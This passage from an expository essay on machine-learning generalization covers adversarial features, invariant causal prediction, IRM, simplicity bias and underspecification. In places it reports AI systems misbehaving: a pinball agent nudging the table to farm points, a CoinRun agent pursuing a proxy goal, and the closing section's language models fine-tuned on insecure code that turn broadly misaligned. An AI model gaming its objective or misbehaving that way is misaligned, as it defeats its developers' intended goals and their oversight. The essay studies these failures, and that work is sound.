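It works less well when the methods share a bias. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on wrong-label images made with a single network. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples, which suggests that different designs pick up similar fragile features. This might be because the patterns are real, because the designs process images in similar ways, or because everyone used the same photographs. Ten different networks trained on data from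 the same two hospital systems could all learn to recognise the metal token. Buckner adds that researchers who do not know which design choice produces a feature will not know what to vary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the earlier conclusion after testing different kinds of training, including self-supervised learning, in which a network learns without human labels.

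The remaining test is to change the feature and see whether the outcome changes. While living in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through one forest on sunny days, probably because of the flickering light. The jagged pattern in Buckner's vision perfectly predicted the presence of the forest, but treating the migraine would not have changed the forest. By contrast, if scientists could produce a chosen fold by changing the pattern that a network detects in a protein, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was more than an artefact.

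This test is too strict if the aim is only to predict. The brightness of the night predicts the tides fairly well without affecting them. Buckner accepts that some sciences may have to settle for a pattern that holds in many situations. The test is also easy to misapply, because it requires intervening on the world and not just on the model's input. Altering the pixels in the panda image changed the network's answer, which showed that the network used those pixels but didn't show anything about pandas.

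Passing the test may not be enough either. In the CoinRun training levels, moving right did lead to the coin, so an experimenter who changed the agent's direction would have found a real effect, but one that depended on where the coin was.

### When a network is right and nobody knows why

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Machine-learning researchers use the name for models that succeed by using cues that will not be there later. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes a network that beat human scores at a computer version of pinball. It nudged the table so that the ball kept passing over a high-scoring switch, and hardly used the flippers, though a real machine would soon have stopped the game in response to the nudging.

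Boge is also concerned with the opposite case, the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, in which the cues are sound but scientists have no concept for them. The network would keep predicting correctly, but its users could not explain why or build a theory on its success.

Boge's evidence that this could happen comes mostly from physics. In one study, researchers trained a network on simulated particle collisions without directly giving it the mass of a new particle, which physicists calculate from the other measurements. When they removed the information about mass from the data, the network's performance in one version of the task fell to the level of guessing, so it had evidently been using the mass or something equivalent.

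Another network, SciNet, learned to predict a pendulum's motion after compressing its past positions into three numbers. One tracked the spring constant in the equation of motion, another tracked the damping, and the third barely varied. Physicists could recognise the two constants because they already knew the equation and could plot the network's numbers against them. With a system that nobody understands, they would not know what to plot the numbers against. Boge therefore expects methods for inspecting networks to help only partly. The examples show that a network can find a known quantity on its own, which makes it plausible that one could find an unknown quantity, but no network in these examples did so.

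Boge thinks present networks have "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts in the full sense. These are internal structures that function as a concept in one set of tasks but not in some others. Proxy goals are much like this, and in both cases anyone who sees only the first set of tasks will have difficulty telling the proxy from the real concept or goal.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) questions the common belief that a network must have learned human concepts if it does a human task well. A network could get the same score at telling sweaters from shoes by using any of four features: their overall shape, which defines the classes; shoelaces, which people also treat as a clue; a texture typical of sweaters, which people ignore; or a background that happens to appear with sweaters in one dataset.

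Freiesleben finds mixed evidence on whether neural networks learn human concepts. Developers can often adapt a trained network to a related task with little new data, so at least some of its features are more than accidents of one dataset. Tests with sets of example images indicate that some networks use familiar concepts, such as the colour red for fire engines, but these tests can only look for concepts that people already have examples of. Adversarial examples are evidence against networks relying on human concepts. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, but is more doubtful that single units inside a network store the human ones. Freiesleben also guesses that the useful concepts people do not use far outnumber the ones they do.

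Sometimes the network may give a feature the wrong weight. A patch of the panda's fur might really resemble a gibbon's, but the animal's shape should have counted for more. Deleting the texture feature would then be the wrong repair.

The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar features is not sharp. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given each one. They did much better than chance on most of the images. Boge replies that these images are only a selection, and that people would do worse with others.

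### What this means for a learned goal

Ordinary judgement is of little help when a model relies on an unfamiliar feature. A doctor can judge whether fast breathing will still be a useful sign in another country, but nobody can judge by eye whether an invisible texture will persist in that country's photographs. That is a good reason for a developer to investigate before release, but it is not evidence that the correlation will fail. The feature might reflect a real regularity, like the contrasts in a bird's plumage, or a spurious one, like the hospital's token.

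The investigation should include finding out who might interfere with the model's input. A non-robust feature can be reliable for years on undisturbed images and fail as soon as someone has a motive to reverse it. Buckner mentions stickers that made a recognition system read a stop sign as a yield sign. This weakness matters less in a laboratory where nobody gains from deceiving the model.

Whether the developers meant the model to use the feature depends on what the model uses it for. If they want the model to detect pneumonia and don't mind how, an invisible pattern in the lung that reliably indicates pneumonia serves their goal. But if the model's goal is to produce the pattern itself, the pattern could occur without the thing the developers care about, or the reverse, in situations they cannot picture. They would also have trouble listing that goal among the ones the model might have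 learned.

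## Testing whether a relationship holds across environments

Developers can check whether a texture they cannot see predicted pneumonia equally well at each hospital where they already have data. Here, an environment is a source of data or a condition under which people collected it, such as a hospital, a country or a year. Several formal methods search for invariant predictors, whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. The methods come with proofs, but there is little evidence that they help on real data, and their results depend heavily on the choice of environments.

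### Why causal relations should be stable

Suppose air pollution causes a lung disease and the disease causes a cough. If a city closes a factory, pollution falls, but a given level of pollution should still produce as much disease as before. The link between the disease and the cough changes more easily. Once pharmacies start selling an effective cough medicine, a patient without a cough may still have the disease.

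Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, state the general principle that the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same when something changes the other variables, as long as nothing interferes with the outcome itself. This may not hold if a cause is left out. For example, if pollution and smoking both cause a disease but nobody recorded smoking, a city with more smokers will have more disease at the same level of pollution.

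Testing whether a relationship holds across environments requires knowing which environment each example came from, and standard practice in machine learning discards that information. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a popular image collection, originally came from different writers under different conditions. Its compilers shuffled them so that the training and test images had similar mixes of writers, which hid any pattern that held for some writers and not others. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) recommends keeping the sources separate. It gives the example of cows photographed in two countries, where 80% of the cows in one country's photographs and 90% in the other's stand in green pastures. The difference shows that the link between cows and grass varies, whereas a cow's shape should identify it equally well in both countries.

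### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned the principle into a procedure called invariant causal prediction. It starts from a table of measured variables *X*, an outcome *Y*, and a label for the environment *e* that each row came from. It assumes that some set of variables *S*\* predicts *Y* through the same equation everywhere. In the linear version, the equation is

$$Y^e=\mu+X^e\gamma^*+\varepsilon^e,$$

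where *μ* is a constant and the coefficients *γ*\* are zero for every variable outside *S*\*. The noise *ε* must be independent of the variables in *S*\* and have the same distribution in every environment. The variables themselves can be distributed differently in each one.

Since *S*\* is unknown, the procedure tests every possible set of variables to see whether a regression on that set has the same coefficients and the same spread of errors in every environment. It rejects the set if the differences are too large to put down to chance at a chosen level *α*, such as 5%. The output, *Ŝ*, contains only the variables that appear in every set it did not reject.

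In the lung disease example, let *X*₁ be pollution, *Y* the severity of the disease and *X*₂ the severity of the cough. *Y* equals *X*₁ plus noise of variance 1, and *X*₂ equals *Y* plus noise of variance 1. The two environments are cities that differ only in the variance of pollution, which is 10 in one city and 20 in the other.

| Variables used to predict *Y* | First city | Second city | Result |
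|---|---|---|---|
| None | error variance 11 | error variance 21 | rejected |
| Pollution | coefficient 1, error variance 1 | the same | accepted |
| Cough | coefficient 0.92, error variance 0.92 | coefficient 0.95, error variance 0.95 | rejected, given enough data |
| Pollution and cough | coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | the same | accepted |

The procedure selects pollution because it is the only variable in both accepted sets. It excludes the cough, even though the cough's relation to the disease, given the pollution, was stable in these two cities. If a third city sold cough medicine that made coughs a less reliable sign of the disease, the procedure would also reject the set containing both pollution and the cough.

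The guarantee is that

$$P\big[\hat S\subseteq S^*\big]\ge 1-\alpha.$$

With *α* at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the answer contains no variable from outside *S*\*. The procedure intersects all the sets that the test does not reject, so a variable from outside *S*\* can appear in the answer only if the test wrongly rejects *S*\* itself, which happens with probability at most *α*. The guarantee does not cover how many of the true causes the procedure will find, and an empty answer always satisfies it.

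Peters and colleagues illustrate the method with data on gene activity from experiments that disabled other genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the test rejected the empty set. Once they accounted for a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. For YMR321C, the method would then return either YPL273W or no genes, depending on whether some set without YPL273W also passed.

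People seldom know which variables changed between environments, and the procedure does not require them to. But it does assume that no change acted directly on the outcome, and the asthma rule shows how easily this assumption can fail. If one hospital sends asthmatic patients to intensive care and another does not, the relation between asthma and death will differ between them when the table leaves out treatment. Including treatment may make the relation the same at both.

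The environments also have to differ. With only one environment, the empty set of predictors always passes, so the method identifies no causes. Splitting one dataset at random does not help, because both halves follow the same distribution. Splitting by another variable can help, but only if the outcome does not affect that variable. For example, dividing patients by whether they later died could create or destroy the relations being tested. Adding environments never reduces the set of causes that the method could identify in principle, though dividing limited data into more environments leaves fewer cases in each.

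### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction needs variables that are meaningful individually, unlike the pixels in a photograph. The number of sets to test also doubles with each extra variable, so 20 variables give more than a million sets. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) so that a neural network could learn the stable features itself. They also dropped the requirement that the noise be the same in every environment, and required only that the average outcome for given features be the same.

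IRM splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. Write *R*ᵉ for the average error in environment *e*, and ℰ for the set of training environments. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal E.$$

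The sum on the left is the ordinary training error. The condition on the right requires *w* to be the best classifier for those features in each environment separately. If the features include grass, the best classifier for one country will weight grass differently from the best classifier for the other, so no single *w* can satisfy the condition.

Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment again each time the representation changed. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

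$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here Φ produces the whole prediction, and *w* is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The gradient, ∇, measures how quickly the error would change if *w* moved away from 1. The gradient is zero in an environment when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error there. λ sets how much weight stability gets relative to accuracy, and when it is zero, IRMv1 is the same as ordinary training.

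### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on a task designed to mislead ordinary training. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then switched a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time. They coloured the images red or green so that the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment, the colour matches the label only 10% of the time.

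A short calculation shows how the penalty detects colour. Write the two labels as −1 and +1, do the same for shape and colour, and measure error by the average squared difference. If a predictor multiplies one feature by a number *a*, and *c*ₑ is the correlation between that feature and the label, then

$$R^e(w\cdot\Phi)=w^2a^2-2wa\,c_e+1, \qquad \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e=2a(a-c_e).$$

For colour, *c*ₑ is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so no value of *a* except 0 makes the gradient zero in both. For shape, *c*ₑ is 0.5 in both, so *a* = 0.5 makes the penalty zero. The best fixed predictor from colour, *a* = 0.7, has a total error of 1.02 and a penalty of 0.039λ. The predictor from shape has a total error of 1.5 and no penalty. The shape predictor therefore has the lower sum of error and penalty only when λ is greater than about 12.

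The published results are averages over ten runs:

| Model | Correct in training environments | Correct in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training produced a model that relied mostly on colour and did far worse than guessing when the colours reversed. Compared with that model, the IRM model's accuracy was nearly 17 percentage points lower in training and about 50 points higher in the test. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the IRM model was still not perfectly invariant. A model trained on grey images did better because the researchers had removed the colour, which they could do only because they knew colour was the problem.

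### When stable predictors are still the wrong ones

Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST, which has one misleading feature, but they may not be enough when there are two. Suppose that each image also has a border, which matches the label 90% of the time in the first environment, 80% in the second and 10% in the test, and that colour and border err independently. A model could ignore shape and count how many of the two features point to each label. When both point to the same label, that label is correct 97.3% of the time in each training environment. When they disagree, either label is equally likely. The relationship between the count and the label is therefore invariant across the training environments. A model that uses the count is right 85% of the time in training, more often than one that uses shape, but only 10% of the time in the test.

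A third environment in which each feature matched the label 70% of the time would expose the count, because agreement between the two would then be right only 84.5% of the time. With more misleading features, there are more combinations that could happen to balance, and more environments are needed to rule them out. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models. If the input has *d* dimensions and the representation keeps *r* of them, they need roughly

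$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently varied environments to be sure that what is invariant in training is invariant everywhere. For 100 dimensions, of which the representation keeps 10, that is about 100 environments. They call this result pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear models such as neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues later identified major failure cases of IRM, as Nastl and Hardt note in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), and other researchers responded with several modified versions.

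Another gap in the theory is that the condition on *w* restricts a model only when the same feature values appear in more than one environment. If a network can identify the hospital system perfectly, as Zech and colleagues' network nearly could, it can apply one rule to NIH scans and another to Mount Sinai scans, each the best rule for its own hospitals. Together, the two rules form a single classifier that is optimal in both environments, so IRM's condition allows the network to use the hospital as a sign of pneumonia. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that environments without overlapping inputs are a difficult case. In Colored MNIST, both colours appear in both training environments, so the network cannot avoid the penalty this way.

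IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, has failed on close variants of its original example, Colored MNIST. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a test on a different set of coloured digits, using the original code and two ways of dividing the images into environments. In one division, the two colours for each label appeared in a ratio of 60 to 40 in the first environment and 40 to 60 in the second. IRM did no better than ordinary training under either division, while a model trained on grey images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) documents further failures of IRMv1 on variations of Colored MNIST, most clearly when colour is the stable feature and shape is not.

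*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) found that many algorithms learned representations that were invariant across the training environments but not on data from unseen environments. The less invariant a representation was on the unseen data, the larger the model's errors tended to be.

### Results on real data

Domain generalization means training a model on several environments so that it will work in a new one. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who had proposed IRM, compared specialised methods with ordinary training on pooled data. They used a test suite called DomainBed to evaluate 14 algorithms on seven image datasets under the same rules. None of the specialised methods, including IRM, did systematically better than ordinary training. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal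 Domain Generalization?* (2026), the comparison showed that most of the gains reported earlier came from inconsistent evaluation.

Some methods do better in more recent comparisons, but IRM does not. The PACS dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and models are tested on the style left out of their training. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists average PACS scores of 83.8% for ordinary training and 81.1% for IRM. IRM did worst on sketches, scoring 71.1% against 77.1% for ordinary training. The method with the highest average, 87.3%, also changes the design of the network, so its score does not isolate the effect of seeking invariance.

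Nastl and Hardt tested the causal idea more directly. They took 16 prediction tasks about people, such as whether someone has diabetes, is unemployed or will vote, each with data from different groups or places. Using published research, they sorted the features into those that almost certainly affect the outcome, a wider set that arguably do, and the rest. For diabetes, where the environments were racial groups, they classed education and former smoking as almost certainly causal. Obesity was only arguably causal, because people with diabetes may also gain weight from their treatment. They classed high blood pressure as an effect of diabetes.

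The researchers trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature were the most accurate in new environments, within statistical error. They also tended to lose less accuracy when moved to those environments. The models with only causal features did poorly in seven tasks, where they mostly predicted the more common outcome. In the five tasks where the researchers could identify effects of the outcome, adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments, even though the effects alone predicted no better than a constant guess.

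Methods that search for stable relations automatically did no better. On the eight tasks where the researchers could run them, IRM and four similar methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of six tasks. The method is cautious because it returns a variable only if every accepted set includes it, but this left developers with nothing to use in the other five tasks.

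Nastl and Hardt doubt that data like these meet the theory's assumptions, though they do not dispute the theory itself. They argue that supporters of causal methods should now find real datasets where the methods work. They suggest a simple explanation for their result. If a new place has the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best possible predictor in the old place is still the best in the new one, whether or not its features are causes. They also point out that social scientists do not expect causal relations to hold everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

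Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ordinary training so often performs better. The available environments usually contain too little information to identify the invariant features, and even when they contain enough, those features alone may predict weakly where the model will be used. In the two-city example, dropping the cough doubled the error variance from 0.5 to 1 and would have brought no benefit in any city where coughs kept the same meaning.

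### Whether the benchmarks test the right thing

Defenders of causal methods reply that these comparisons don't include the changes the methods are designed for. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks in which Nastl and Hardt had found the largest gaps. Many of the supposedly causal features were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between environments, including place of birth and race in the income prediction task. For many of the other features, that relation hardly changed. Either the features had been misclassified, or an unmeasured factor affected both the features and the outcome.

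They then simulated data in which the supposed advantage of causal features should appear. The outcome *y* depended on a causal feature *x* and was correlated with several non-causal features **r**:

$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf b^{\top}\mathbf r+\text{noise},$$

with *a* and **b** fixed and *s* = 1 in training. When *s* was still 1 in the test, the model with all the features did better. When *s* was −1, so that the non-causal relations reversed, the model with only *x* did better.

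This explanation of the earlier results is convincing, but it is less useful to developers than it seems. The simulation confirms that causal features predict better when the other features' relationships to the outcome reverse, which nobody disputed. On the real data, the reply concedes that experts who followed published research could not identify the stable features. Machlanski and colleagues could see which features had shifted because they had outcomes from the new environments, which developers usually lack before release.

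Models that do better on familiar data usually also do better on new data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this pattern comes from a fault in the benchmarks and isn't evidence, as some researchers thought, that spurious correlations rarely do much harm. A model that relies heavily on a spurious feature does better on familiar data, so if the new data broke that correlation, the ranking of the models should no longer carry over. The paper derives the conditions under which a change in the data would expose reliance on a spurious feature, and shows that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets it checked still showed the pattern, which suggests that they are poor tests of robustness to spurious correlations.

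This is why ordinary training can win on these datasets without being safe elsewhere, but it does not follow that IRM would win on better ones. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes recommendations from this work, including preferring datasets without accuracy on the line and not averaging results across datasets, because an average can hide important differences.

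Averages can hide failures within a single dataset too. Suppose one model is 5 percentage points worse than another on 60% of the new cases and 15 points better on the remaining 40%. Overall, it is 3 points better, although it is worse on most of the cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used datasets for such groups of cases. According to the MIT EECS article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models on data from one setting and looked for examples from a second setting that the best of those models got wrong. They separated these from examples that were simply hard. Some of the groups they found made up more than half of the new data. A search like this is bound to turn up some groups by chance, but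 chance is a less likely explanation for groups this large whose members share something recognisable.

Language models have similar problems. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked whether tests on new datasets reveal the shortcuts that researchers had already found in question-answering models. Some of the new datasets revealed them less well than an ordinary test on familiar data, partly because the same shortcuts also worked on the new data. For image models, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the environments in standard benchmarks are not well separated and are probably too easy for large models, which may have seen similar or identical pictures in their original training.

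Specialised methods do not necessarily perform better under better tests. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes classifiers, built on language models, that detect malicious prompts and do worse on datasets left out of their training. The gap was 8.4 percentage points for a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy on the left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, probably because the information identifying a dataset overlapped with the information about whether a prompt was malicious, so removing one damaged the other. The researchers did not try every setting of the remedies.

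The most promising recent result concerns developers who have a little labelled data from the place where they will use the model. Kostin and colleagues consider a model that predicts skin cancer from its causes and two symptoms, and is moving to a population with a different range of skin tones. One symptom depends on skin tone, and nobody knows whether the other does too. The developers could therefore rely on the causes alone or on the causes and the second symptom. They train both versions on the old data and use the new cases to choose between them. In a linear model, and given enough old data, the choice is reliable when

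$$\Delta\gtrsim\frac{\log|\mathcal I|}{n_Q},$$

where Δ is the smallest difference in error between the best version and any other, |ℐ| is the number of versions and *n*_Q is the number of labelled cases from the new population. If the difference is much smaller than this, no method can reliably choose the better version. Halving Δ therefore doubles the number of new cases needed. Large changes between populations tend to make the difference larger, so causal knowledge helps most when the change is large. Here the causal knowledge narrows the choice to a few candidates, and data from the new setting makes the choice.

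### Why grue passes the test

Goodman's riddle shows why the new cases matter. Suppose someone examines emeralds from ten countries before 2030 and treats each country as an environment. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" (green if examined before 2030, blue otherwise) both hold in all ten. Emeralds from another hundred countries would not distinguish the two claims if they were also examined before 2030.

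The same is true of IRM in general. For any predictor *f*, the construction from the no-free-lunch proof gives a rival *f*\* that matches it on all the training inputs and differs elsewhere. Then

$$R^e(w\cdot f^*)=R^e(w\cdot f)\quad\text{for every } w \text{ and every } e\in\mathcal E.$$

The two have equal errors and equal penalties, so no choice of λ can separate them. Invariant causal prediction has the same limitation. The variable for whether the date is after 2030 has the same value in every row of the table, so no test on that table can show that it matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, makes a similar point about ordinary shortcuts, that the data cannot show a shortcut is unstable if every training environment contains it.

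The theorem for linear models extends invariance from a limited number of environments to every environment only by assuming that the stable relation is linear. This assumption rules out grue before anyone looks at the data, because a rule that switches at a set date is not linear. As with Goodman's colour words, which rules count as linear depends on the quantities that someone chose to measure.

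Testing across environments rules out many grue-like rules. Emeralds from Africa refute a rule that holds only for South American stones, and scans from a third hospital can refute one that works only at the first two. But the environments have to differ in whatever the rule depends on. Whoever chooses them must therefore first judge which differences between old and new cases they can ignore, and an account of projectible patterns was supposed to provide the basis for that judgment. A researcher who collects data from several countries but only one make of scanner assumes that the make will not matter or will not change.

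Arjovsky and colleagues come close to saying this when they call a correlation spurious if "we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it did in the past. Choosing environments puts such expectations into the data. Some methods try to avoid this choice. EIIL, which Ye and colleagues describe, infers unlabelled environments automatically, but it can only divide up the data it receives. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every CoinRun level in the training set, it will be there in every group, however an algorithm divides the levels.

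In practice, developers need to cover only the differences that could plausibly arise. A hospital may buy new scanners, admit sicker patients or change how it stores images, and developers can look for data in which each change has already happened. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which changes many things at once that researchers could not. These tests will still cover only the changes that somebody thought of or that have already occurred.

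### Stable relations that nobody intended

Even a perfect test of stability would show only whether a relationship holds across environments, not whether the developer should want the model to use it. If portable scanners are associated with pneumonia at every hospital, an invariance method has no basis for removing the link, even if it is of little use to a doctor.

IRM looks for whatever stays the same across environments, so it is supposed to find shape in the original Colored MNIST and colour in the variation where colour is the stable feature. Someone who wants a model to recognise digits would want it to use shape in both. The stable feature is also the wanted one in the original because the researchers arranged it that way.

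Knowing which stable relations are causal is also not enough to decide which ones a model should rely on. Symptoms are effects of a disease, yet a doctor will usually want a diagnostic model to use them. A person's race may affect their income through discrimination, but a lender may still not want a model to use race when deciding on a loan. In both cases, the developers first have to decide what the model is for.

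## Which of the fitting rules a network tends to learn

When several rules fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias and on chance. In experiments, small networks strongly tended to learn rules that are simple in a particular sense. Experiments on language models have found that training on one narrow subject can change behaviour on many others. Neither tendency reliably leads a network to learn the rule its developers intended.

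### The preference for simple features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured this preference directly in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (this is a different Shah from the one who wrote about goal misgeneralization). They made artificial datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly, but some were simpler than others. They counted a feature as simpler if a classifier needed fewer straight cuts to separate the two classes using that feature alone. The simplest feature needed one cut, with one class above it and the other below. For a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed four cuts.

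To find out which features trained networks used, the researchers shuffled one feature's values among the examples so they no longer matched the labels. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the others made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. But when the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones perfectly.

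The same thing happened with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the images by the digit and ignored the vehicle completely. One of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

A small calculation suggests why this happens. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let the simple feature *x*₁ equal *y*. Let the complex feature *x*₂ be 0 for one class and, for the other class, −1 or 1 equally often. Then

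$$\mathbb E[\,y\,x_1\,]=1,\qquad \mathbb E[\,y\,x_2\,]=0.$$

Early in training, each weight changes roughly in proportion to how well its feature correlates with the label, so the weight on *x*₁ grows immediately while the weight on *x*₂ hardly changes. By the time the network could combine its units to use *x*₂, it already classifies nearly everything correctly with *x*₁, and few errors remain to learn from. For a similar dataset and a network with one hidden layer, the weight on the simple feature provably ends up larger by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

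Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones are more accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training solved the problem.

These datasets are artificial, and their simple features are much simpler than the others. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier studies relied on such data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. In real photographs, it is usually unclear how to count the pieces that a background or a texture needs, so the 2020 paper's suggestion that spurious features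 tend to be the simple ones is still only a plausible hypothesis.

### Why the simple rule may not be the intended one

The images of digits and vehicles show why we cannot infer which rule developers intended from which rule is simplest. A developer who wanted a vehicle classifier could use the same data and training as one who wanted a digit reader, but the trained network would satisfy only the second developer.

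Shah and colleagues give a more natural example, telling white swans from bears. A classifier that uses only colour will be right about nearly every animal except polar bears. One that uses shape could be right about polar bears too, but shape is harder to compute from pixels, even though people may find it the more obvious clue.

A preference for simplicity helps against rules like grue, because learning the extra exception doesn't improve a network's performance in training. In CoinRun, however, the proxy goal may well have been easier to learn than the intended one, since an agent can run to the right without finding the coin on the screen.

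A network's preference for simple rules can also cause harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that even when the training data contain equal numbers of examples from two groups, a model can do worse on one because that group's examples are more complex for it, so balancing the dataset would not correct the disparity.

### When chance decides

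Simplicity doesn't always determine which rule a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that training the same network twice often produces quite different rules. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere.

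They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and *D* the number of days for which they stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people *I* follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx\Big(\beta-\frac1D\Big)I.$$

Early case counts determine only the difference β − 1/*D*. If infections grow by about 10% a day, β could be 0.3 with *D* = 5, or 0.15 with *D* = 20. Both pairs fit the early data, but infections would peak at about 6% of the population with the first pair and 30% with the second. The pair a fitting procedure returns depends on the values it starts from.

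The researchers then looked for the same effect in large networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. They also trained 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, varying only the last stage of its training. They gave every copy stress tests, designed to show how a model behaves under a particular change. The figures below are average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

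| Classifier | Ordinary test images | Heavily pixelated images | Images with altered contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) |
| BiT | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The copies were almost indistinguishable on ordinary images, but on pixelated ones the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much. A copy's score on ordinary images did not detectably predict its score on the altered ones. The larger classifier was much more accurate overall but still underspecified.

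The effect also appeared in models meant for practical use. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease caused by diabetes varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions matched human judgements about equally well. The researchers then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions.

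Comparing separately trained copies of a network is an easy way for developers to learn something about a failure. If a spurious feature improves accuracy on the training distribution, every well-trained copy should rely on it, and the developers will have to change the data or the objective. If the copies differ, the data allow a better rule, and some copies may already have learned it. Developers can then choose among the copies if they have a test on which the good and bad rules give different results. But agreement alone is not reassuring, because every network in the digit experiment ignored the vehicles.

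These findings are compatible with a strong simplicity bias. The artificial datasets contained one feature that was much easier to learn than the others, and the networks used it every time. When the rules are about equally easy to learn, small random differences could determine which one a network learns. This may be why changing the seed could change whether agents in the maze with the yellow gem followed colour or shape.

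### Language models that generalize from bad examples

Large language models have already learned a great deal before developers fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller set of examples). Fine-tuning can also change how they behave on tasks very different from those examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and found that the models also misbehaved in ordinary conversation, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

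Developers deliberately rewarded these models for bad answers, so this isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. But the question of which rule a model learns still applies. "Write insecure code" and "behave badly" both fit a dataset that contains only insecure code, and the models moved some way towards the broader rule.

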